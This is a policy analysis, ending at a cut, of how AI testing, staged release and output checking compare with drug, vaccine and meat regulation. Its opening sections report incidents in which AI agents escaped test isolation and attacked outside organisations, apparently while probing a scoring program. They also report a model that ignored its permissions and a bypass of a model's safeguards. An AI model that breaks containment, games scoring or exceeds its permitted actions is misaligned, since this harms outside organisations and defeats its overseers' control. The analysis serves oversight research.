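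The agents had been taking part in a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Halting the agents and delaying its own work could not reverse an intrusion into another company's systems. The intrusion happened before any release, so a check at public release would not have prevented it.

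On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic found these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version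 of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model in February without knowing about the incident.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. An accident during testing can therefore reduce how much testing later models receive.

These break-ins complicate the case for longer tests. A dangerous model with an unintended route to the internet can attack outsiders, and each extra run gives it another chance to do so. A rule that blocks every use of a new model except safety testing, as annawang proposed, would have allowed all four of Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. Developers need to check that the test environment is sealed before they put a capable model inside it, and to watch the test while it runs.

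### How long problems went unnoticed

Overlapping testing with use depends on somebody noticing faults quickly. The delays in these cases varied from two days to about seven months.

| Problem | Began | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 25, 2025 | Two days later | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Launch on June 9, 2026 | Within three days | Amazon researchers |
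| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Five days later; OpenAI traced it to its agents after nine | Disclosure by Hugging Face |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Two weeks later | Bloomberg report |
| First three break-ins by Claude models | April 2026 for the earliest | Disclosed on July 30 | Anthropic's search of transcripts |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR |

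The two quickest discoveries involved models in public use, and the two slowest involved tests. This is partly because flattery is easy to see and many people were looking at ChatGPT, while few people read the logs of a routine evaluation. Six cases can't establish a general rule, and a subtle fault in a public model could also go unnoticed for months. But these cases suggest that developers watched their tests less closely than their products, even though the tests were designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

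The delays also help in judging whether the steps of a staged release are far enough apart. If steps are two weeks apart, a developer that notices a fault within two days can stop the next step. A fault like those in the last two rows would go through several steps before anyone knew about it. The interval between steps should therefore depend on how long the developer's monitoring takes to find the kind of fault the developer is worried about. Developers could measure this by planting known faults and timing how long they take to find.

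### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do. Testers found the problem before release and the company accepted the commercial loss of holding the model back, which is how a release gate should work. This protected the public from a faulty product, but the risks that METR describes, such as theft and internal misuse, remain for as long as OpenAI keeps the model.

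The public learned of the decision from a newspaper. Without that report, outsiders would have seen only a longer gap before OpenAI's next model. Smaller successes are even less visible. When testers find a fault early and the developer retrains the model, the launch looks the same as one where there was nothing to find. Announced pauses, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, are exceptions.

Nobody can use these cases to work out how often testing succeeds, because failures that reach outsiders tend to become news, while faults caught in time may get a line in a system card or no mention. Some failures are missing from the record too, as Anthropic's fourth break-in was for about seven months. To estimate a success rate, outsiders would need to know how many checkpoints each developer tested, how many it changed or rejected as a result, and how many serious faults appeared later in the ones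 it approved. Developers already have most of these numbers and could publish them without revealing how any dangerous behaviour works.

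## Checking outputs before they are used

Most of the faults in those incidents did harm through something a model wrote or did, so a developer could check each output as well as test the model. A model that has had little testing may be tolerable if somebody verifies every piece of code, proof or action before it takes effect. Without those checks, testing before release is the only safeguard.

Suppose that checkers examine a share c of the outputs and catch a share d of the faults in what they examine. The share of faults that gets through is

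1 − c × d

Checkers who examine every output and catch 99% of the faults miss 1% of them. If they have time to examine only half of the outputs, they miss 50.5% of the faults, and catching every fault in the half they examine would only reduce that to 50%.

### When output checks can replace testing

The argument works best when checking an output takes much less work than producing it and is much more reliable. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but a computer can confirm the answer with one multiplication. It then doesn't matter how the model found the factors or how it behaved in tests.

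For output checks to be enough, harm must also come only through the output. Checking the code a model writes does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights. When the user is the danger, the provider has to do the checking, usually with classifiers, because someone who wants help with a weapon will not reject a useful answer.

Even where both conditions hold, the check can fail. Outputs may arrive faster than anyone can read them, or contain faults too subtle for the reader to notice. An AI agent's actions may also take effect before anyone has looked at them.

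### Code review when output doubles

Software companies already check most outputs before use. A programmer submits a change to the code as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this review process at one software company as its staff took up AI, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

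| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Each developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. At the start, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase.

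Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. If only reviewers who comment read closely enough to catch faults, then 79% of faults would now get through, up from 61%, even if those reviewers caught every fault in what they reviewed. That assumption is too harsh, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say, but it shows that the 68% figure guarantees little.

Even so, the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been doing a good job. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures are better at ruling out a sudden collapse in quality than a rare, serious flaw. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same faults as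 the AI that wrote the code.

This is a single company with unlimited AI budgets, so its output probably grew more than most. In public code, review has declined less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Unreviewed code matters particularly in AI research because it may help to train or test the next model.

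*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who had worked little on the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the riskiest changes.

AI-written code does not seem to be quicker to review, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

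A developer that shortens testing because staff will review the model's code should measure how much of it they actually review. A written policy of reviewing everything is poor evidence that they do, especially once the model has increased the number of changes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Outputs are easier to check in mathematics because a computer can do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the computer confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.

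On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

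Those 17 corrections affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum error rate because nobody had checked them all. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that 719 manuscripts remained on October 29. Either few of the others contain fatal errors or few people have read them closely. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times). Poor writing makes review harder. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

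Bañuelos also describes how Constantin Kogler, a mathematician at Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof found by GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 100 proofs would take 2,000 person-days, or about nine years of work for one person. A model that took three hours per proof could produce them in under two weeks. Some of the ten days went on writing, so checking alone would be faster, but it would still take far longer than producing the proofs. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained only ten results, few enough for specialists to read one by one.

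Outputs need to be checked even when the developer is confident in them. OpenAI attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Experts thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but they rejected one that OpenAI had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgement. OpenAI published a Lean version of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. The code therefore didn't confirm that proof, although Hansen thinks it does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

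Somebody also has to check that a formal statement means what people think it means. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, software verifies solutions automatically, but new problems go through review. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that mathematicians found one of Astra's results less novel than it had first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019.

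A false proof in a public repository does little direct harm, and OpenAI can correct it while keeping the earlier version available. So it is reasonable to publish before checking, provided that readers know which results a computer has verified. But Bañuelos points out that young researchers can't tell whether to continue with a problem that an unchecked proof may have solved.

By contrast, a committee of five physicists is holding back OpenAI's 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, until they are convinced it is correct. This keeps a faulty proof out of circulation, but it also prevents other experts from looking for errors. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI announced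 the Yang–Mills result while the proof was still withheld, so the public heard a claim that nobody outside could examine. It would have been better to delay the announcement too.

### Research that only experts can judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

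The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, so checking that the code ran would have found little wrong. The faults were in the reasoning. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as substantive findings. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Newer models may do better, but a more convincing paper would also be harder to check.

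Automated review was more useful than it appears from the final papers. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing. If the AI reviewers could have blocked publication, they would have stopped both papers, though they might also have stopped good ones.

The human check was thorough because the graders had already spent months on the same questions. It still took days, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Ordinary peer review is quicker but much less consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

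An inconsistent check is easy to beat when a system can produce many outputs with little effort. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad paper in ten, a system that submits ten bad papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer could publicise the acceptances and never disclose the failures. The same problem arises inside a company if an agent can keep resubmitting rejected code until a reviewer approves it. Companies therefore need to record failed attempts and limit how many times an agent can resubmit.

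### Holding an output or reviewing it later

Reviewers can hold an output until they have approved it, or let people use it and review it afterwards. Holding delays every output. If a team submits 31 changes a day and its reviewers can read 15, the backlog after 20 working days is 320 changes, more than four weeks of reading. Reviewers will then be tempted to approve changes without reading them.

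Reviewing outputs after they are used avoids the delay of holding them, and reviewers can save time by checking only a sample. But other people may build on a faulty output before anyone finds the fault, which makes it more expensive to remove. Suppose that one output in 100 is faulty and that holding each output costs $10 in lost time. If late discovery adds $500 to the damage from a fault, not holding outputs costs an average of $5 each, so later review is cheaper. If it adds $5,000, the average is $50, and holding is cheaper. When the damage is severe and irreversible, later review can only help prevent the next case.

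For an agent, holding outputs means approving actions before they happen. An agent might issue 2,000 commands in a day, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to approve them. It is more practical to let the agent work freely in a sealed copy of the system and hold only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting the original data. This works only if the agent cannot escape the copy, and some of the agents in the previous section found ways out. A developer that relies on such holds still has to test beforehand whether the model tries to get around them.

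### What meat and vaccine batches can teach

Some industries test batches before sale, even when they have made the same product for years. In the US, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tests samples of meat for dangerous bacteria and drug residues. It used to ask companies to hold a tested batch until the results came in, but did not require it. Some companies shipped the meat anyway and had to recall it when a test came back positive. FSIS's *Not Applying the Mark of Inspection Pending Certain Test Results* (2012) made "test and hold" compulsory from February 2013.

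FSIS estimated that the rule could have prevented 49 of the 251 recalls of meat, poultry and processed egg products between 2007 and 2010, according to Food Safety Magazine. Of those 49 recalls, 25 were for Listeria, 23 for a dangerous strain of E. coli and one for Salmonella. Only one involved known illnesses. In 2008 two people fell ill from chicken salad that had gone on sale before its test result arrived, and one of them died.

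FSIS estimated the benefits at $12.8 million to $37.8 million a year, nearly all from avoiding recalls. American plants would have to spend a one-time total of $703,000 to $2.87 million, mainly on freezers. Holding products cost little because most negative results came back within one or two days and most plants already held the products they tested. Companies could also move a batch elsewhere while they waited, as long as they kept control of it and did not sell it. Running unreviewed code in a sealed environment follows the same principle.

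The rule covered only batches that FSIS itself tested. Food safety blogger Phyllis Entis called it a step forward but noted that the agency tested only a small fraction of the meat supply (Food Safety News, 2012). Companies had objected that they might test less if the rule also covered their own tests. An AI rule that required developers to hold only the outputs they chose to check would give them the same reason to check fewer.

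Regulators can be stricter with vaccines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can require a manufacturer to submit samples and test results from each batch, or lot, and can forbid distribution until the agency releases it. But lot release supplements clinical trials by confirming that each batch matches a vaccine that has already passed them.

Checking AI outputs differs from inspecting meat or regulating vaccines because there is no list of things to look for. Meat inspectors know that Listeria is dangerous and have a test for it. A piece of AI-written code might contain a security hole, a false assumption or a command that deletes the wrong files, and which of these matters depends on how people will use the code. Unlike bacteria, a model might also try to evade the test by hiding what it has done.

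Sampling is also less informative for AI outputs than for meat. Part of a well-mixed batch of sausage meat can represent the rest, but one correct proof is only weak evidence that the next is correct. A fault, however, is a reason to suspect other outputs of the same model. Similarly, FSIS does not treat two production runs of raw beef as separate batches just because the equipment was cleaned between them, since both may contain meat from the same source.

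AI developers can still build a partial list of what to check for. Classifiers look for known kinds of dangerous answer, and automated code checks look for known kinds of security hole. FSIS extended its own list in 2012, when it began testing beef for six more strains of E. coli. Pre-release tests of the model are one way to find new entries for the list, so a developer that cuts those tests short also weakens its later checks on outputs.

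## Medicines and vaccines: measured effects of shorter and overlapping trials

New drugs and vaccines normally have to pass clinical trials before they go on sale. Those trials usually take years, and patients can die waiting, so regulators have tried speeding up their decisions or letting sales begin before all the trials end. Researchers have counted the safety problems that followed. Most of this evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

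### The phases of a drug trial

A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, while Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in people who have it. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that go on to the next step |
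|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | About 33% |
| III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 300–3,000 | One to four years | 25–30% |
| IV, after approval | What happens in ordinary use? | Several thousand | Varies | Not applicable |

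By these figures, about 6 in 100 drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. Since most candidates fail, companies start with a few dozen people and involve thousands only after the smaller trials have gone well. A staged release of an AI model widens access in a similar way. However, the FDA can halt a drug trial at any phase, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

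After Phase III, the company sends its results to the FDA, which aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. The agency can also require further studies after approval. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, the FDA attached at least one such requirement to 97 of the 110 new medicines it approved between 2009 and 2012.

### Approvals just before a deadline

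For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit on its reviews. Congress then allowed it to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review shortened from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The deadlines also bunched decisions together. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline. A drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as likely as in the eighth, a peak that did not exist before 1992.

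In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether this hurry affected safety. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They first reported rates of 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others.

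The FDA pointed out errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes the correction that July, which gave rates of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many more. The corrected rates represent about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so misclassifying a few drugs can change the result considerably.

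The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for factors such as the disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers who were short of time cut back on late discussions about warnings and on risk-management plans.

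In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question after correcting what they considered clear errors in the data and adding other explanatory factors. They found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had already disputed the 2008 study as an FDA economist, so both sides had a position to defend.

A separate group found a smaller effect in a different set of medicines. In a 2017 study, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reproduced in katheride's *Hot Topics*, on a medical library's website). Medicines approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest.

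Both results may occur because simple cases get approved quickly, while difficult ones are still under review when the deadline approaches. But difficulty alone would not fully explain the 2012 result, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too. Nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random, so the cause remains uncertain. There is moderate evidence that hurrying to meet a deadline is harmful, but these studies give no reason to think that a short review is harmful in itself.

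For AI, this is mainly a warning about fixed launch dates. An outside evaluator who has to finish before an announced launch is working to a deadline, and a worrying result on the last day is as inconvenient as a late question about a drug. A waiting period sets only the earliest date for a decision, so it creates the same pressure only if the company schedules the launch for the day the wait ends.

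### Harms that take years to appear

Downing and colleagues also measured how often new risks were found in medicines after approval. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 medicines (32%) had at least one safety event. There were 123 events: 61 black box warnings, 59 less formal safety announcements and three withdrawals. The FDA nearly always told doctors about the risk and left the medicine on sale.

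The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and only a quarter of first events came within 2.5 years. Delaying every medicine by another 2.5 years would have been a poor way to catch these problems, partly because many came to light through ordinary use. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to one patient in 1,000, by the rule of three. Ordinary use involves far more people, including many who are older or sicker than the trial's volunteers.

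Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that had gone on sale early. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), usually by adding a warning to the label. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose follow-up studies had to include a safety analysis, and on 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it already suspected those drugs, but Mooghali and colleagues think that actively looking for harm helps to find it.

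Likewise, an AI developer that reads more transcripts will report more faults, so a short list of known faults may only mean that few people have looked. Comparisons between models need to account for how closely each developer monitored its models.

### Selling a drug while the confirming trial runs

Accelerated approval is medicine's closest equivalent to testing a model while people use it. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be whether tumours shrink. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, for example by living longer.

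Companies have often been slow to finish these trials. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that nearly half of the drug uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 did not have a completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were recent, so not every unfinished trial was late. Other post-approval studies are often delayed too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 studies that companies had committed to do for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight for review, leaving 60% outstanding. In Europe, companies were late or deviated from what they had agreed in more than a third of conditional approvals, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*.

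Companies withdrew 22% of the cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023 because evidence of a benefit was lacking. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed an effect on how long patients lived. Some of the other trials showed that a drug delayed tumour growth, which may or may not help the patient.

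Drugs that lengthened lives typically moved from accelerated to full approval in 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. The drugs with weaker evidence were therefore sold for longer before full approval. This is partly because a small benefit takes longer to measure, but a company also has less reason to hurry when it expects a poor result and can sell the drug in the meantime.

*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes an extreme case, the leukaemia drug Mylotarg. The FDA approved it in May 2000 and left the design of the confirmatory trial to the company. The trial began in 2004 and stopped about five years later because the drug showed no benefit and several patients had died from its toxicity. Pfizer withdrew Mylotarg in June 2010. The drug was useful, but doctors had given patients too high a dose for ten years. The FDA approved it again at a lower dose in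 2017, after two new trials.

Early sale also extended lives. Naci and colleagues studied 178,708 patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They estimated that early access to 90 cancer treatments gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life in total and cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion. Three treatments, for lung cancer and melanoma, accounted for 68% of those years. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received them for uses that companies later withdrew.

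Early access is therefore worth most when there is strong reason to expect an unusually large benefit. Anthropic could make this argument for Project Glasswing, but it would be harder to make for a slightly better general assistant, because users already have the previous version.

Regulators have also changed the rules to make companies finish their trials. Japan's time-limited approvals for some treatments made from living cells lapse automatically if the company doesn't obtain standard approval in time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the FDA's earlier process for withdrawing an approval as lengthy. A US law signed in December 2022 made the process faster and allowed the agency to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

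An AI developer could use the Japanese approach for a limited release. Access would end on a stated date unless the remaining tests were complete and someone with authority had accepted the results. Without an expiry date, the developer could keep earning money from the model even if the tests took longer than planned, and would have to withdraw customers' access if the results were bad.

### The two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines

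In October 2020 the FDA published the conditions for authorising a Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use. The company had to follow at least half of its Phase III participants for two months or longer after their final dose.

The figure came from experience with earlier vaccines, which showed that harmful immune reactions usually begin within six weeks of vaccination. In 1976, for example, a swine flu vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Most of those cases began within six weeks. Two months covered that period with some margin and also allowed researchers to check that protection lasted beyond the body's first, short-lived response.

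The rule caused a political dispute because it made authorisation before the presidential election on November 3 almost impossible. White House officials objected to the two-month condition and held up the guidance for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA included the condition in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job" on Twitter. The FDA's position was stronger because it had chosen the two-month figure before seeing any Phase III results and could give a biological reason for it.

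The safety condition delayed Pfizer and BioNTech's application by only about 11 days because the wait overlapped with the rest of the trial. The companies began Phase III on July 27 and gave about 44,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo. They announced their first results on November 9. Once they had the safety data, they applied for authorisation on November 20 and received it on December 11.

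The trial could measure effectiveness quickly because it depended on the number of infections. The final analysis included 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented

1 − 8/162 = 95%

of cases. Recruiting more people, or running the trial where the virus was spreading fast, produced those cases sooner. Neither could shorten the safety follow-up, because a reaction that takes six weeks to develop takes six weeks in any number of people.

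Companies saved time elsewhere by overlapping steps they normally take in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three phases as one continuous trial and started the large phase while still following the first volunteers. Several manufacturers made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government took on much of the financial risk by paying for production or agreeing to buy doses. If a vaccine had failed, the manufacturer would have thrown those doses away, and nobody outside the trials would have received one.

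Russia let release overlap with testing when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before Phase III had begun. The vaccine later performed well in a large trial, but the government could not have known at the time of approval that it would.

After release, the American vaccines turned out to have rare side effects that the trials had missed. The Pfizer trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, so by the rule of three it could only exclude a reaction that affected more than about one person in 7,000. In April 2021 regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six of the nearly seven million people vaccinated developed a dangerous kind of blood clot. In June the FDA added a warning to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines about heart inflammation, which occurred mainly in young men.

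Both reactions usually began within about two weeks of a dose, well inside the two-month window. They were so rare that a longer trial of the same size would probably have missed them too. Regulators found them quickly because millions of people had received the vaccines and doctors were reporting unusual illnesses.

### What a model lacks that a vaccine has

The two-month rule depended on a clear measure of success, a product that did not change, and a known period in which harm would appear. A frontier AI model partly meets the first two conditions, but very little is known about when its harms would appear.

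Carpenter and Ezell examine whether "approval regulation" could work for frontier AI. They define this as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. One of their main doubts is whether the risks can be measured. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is common enough to have standard measurements and well-understood odds. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and that it may cause harms no tester has imagined. They compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

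Some AI tests do have clear endpoints, such as whether a model completes a simulated attack on a company network. But these are surrogate endpoints, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, and their link to real harm is uncertain. A test can overstate the danger, as biology benchmarks may have done for the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, or understate it if real attackers have better tools than the testers. Developers need the equivalent of confirmatory trials to learn which of their quick tests predict real harm.

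Stability is easier to achieve. A developer can freeze a model's weights so that every copy is identical. But users interact with a whole system, which also includes tools, instructions and safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning or new software around a model can change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one that needs its own approval. For a hosted model, a regulator could approve one combination of weights, tools and safeguards and require new tests when any of them changes. This would not work for published weights, because users can alter them without telling anyone.

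A general-purpose model's range of uses is harder to define. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and doctors control who gets it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues that FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models would have to consider not only the model but also where people use it and how competent they are. The same answer about chemistry might be harmless when given to a trained chemist but dangerous when given to a teenager. Approving a model for one restricted use, such as defensive cybersecurity by trusted partners, would be much closer to drug approval than approving it for general release would be.

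AI models have no equivalent of the six-week immune reaction. A model's weights don't change on their own after training, and a jailbreak exists from the first day, even if nobody finds it until later. How long it took to find the faults described earlier mostly depended on how closely people were looking. Harms to users, such as dependence on a chatbot, may take a typical amount of time to develop, and so may faults that appear only after an agent has worked for weeks. Researchers would have to measure the timing of each separately.

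Extra computing and staff can therefore replace more of the waiting for AI than for vaccines. The FDA could justify two months of follow-up by how long the human body takes to react to a vaccine. Someone who proposes two months of testing for a model has to justify it by the work testers will do in that time, or by evidence on how long a particular kind of fault takes to appear.

Trials also rely on containing harm. A drug's side effects fall mainly on volunteers who accepted the risk, and a failed drug can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone. Carpenter and Ezell share METR's concern about unreleased models, and ask whether a regulator should also have to approve some steps in development, such as large training runs. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, and a Phase I drug trial can't fail in that way. The comparison with manufacturing vaccines in advance is weaker for the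 same reason, because stockpiling an untested vaccine risks only money, while using an untested model internally can already do harm.

Drug regulators also have the advantage of knowing what tests a company runs. Companies must register trials before they start, and *Safe before sale* notes that the FDA's oversight includes approving a developer's protocol. For AI, a protocol could fix the tasks, the number of runs, the computing budget and the result that would block release. The developer could then not drop a test or change the threshold after seeing the score. This would be useful even without a regulator, if the developer filed the protocol with an outside evaluator. The protocol should allow extra tests, because a surprising result often calls for one that nobody planned.

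People who propose a drug-style regulator usually accept that some groundwork has to come first. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but lists measures that governments should pursue first. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* identifies four practical obstacles: defining the market, giving the regulator enough power, surviving legal challenges and avoiding capture by the industry. The FDA's deadlines are relevant to the risk of capture because the agency accepted them in return for industry fees, which by 2008 paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews.

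Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules, such as requirements to report test results and incidents. The FDA itself developed gradually. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could remove dangerous drugs only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach has a weakness for AI, because the first serious failure may be hard to recover from.

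## Aircraft, weapons, reactors and driverless cars: staged approval in engineering

A drug company needs one main approval before selling a drug. Engineers more often approve a machine for limited use, study how it performs and then allow wider use. This approach has let passengers cross oceans and homes draw electricity from reactors while testing continued. It has failed when a company kept information from its regulator, and when a buyer ordered machines faster than testers could find their faults.

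### Aircraft certification and long flights on two engines

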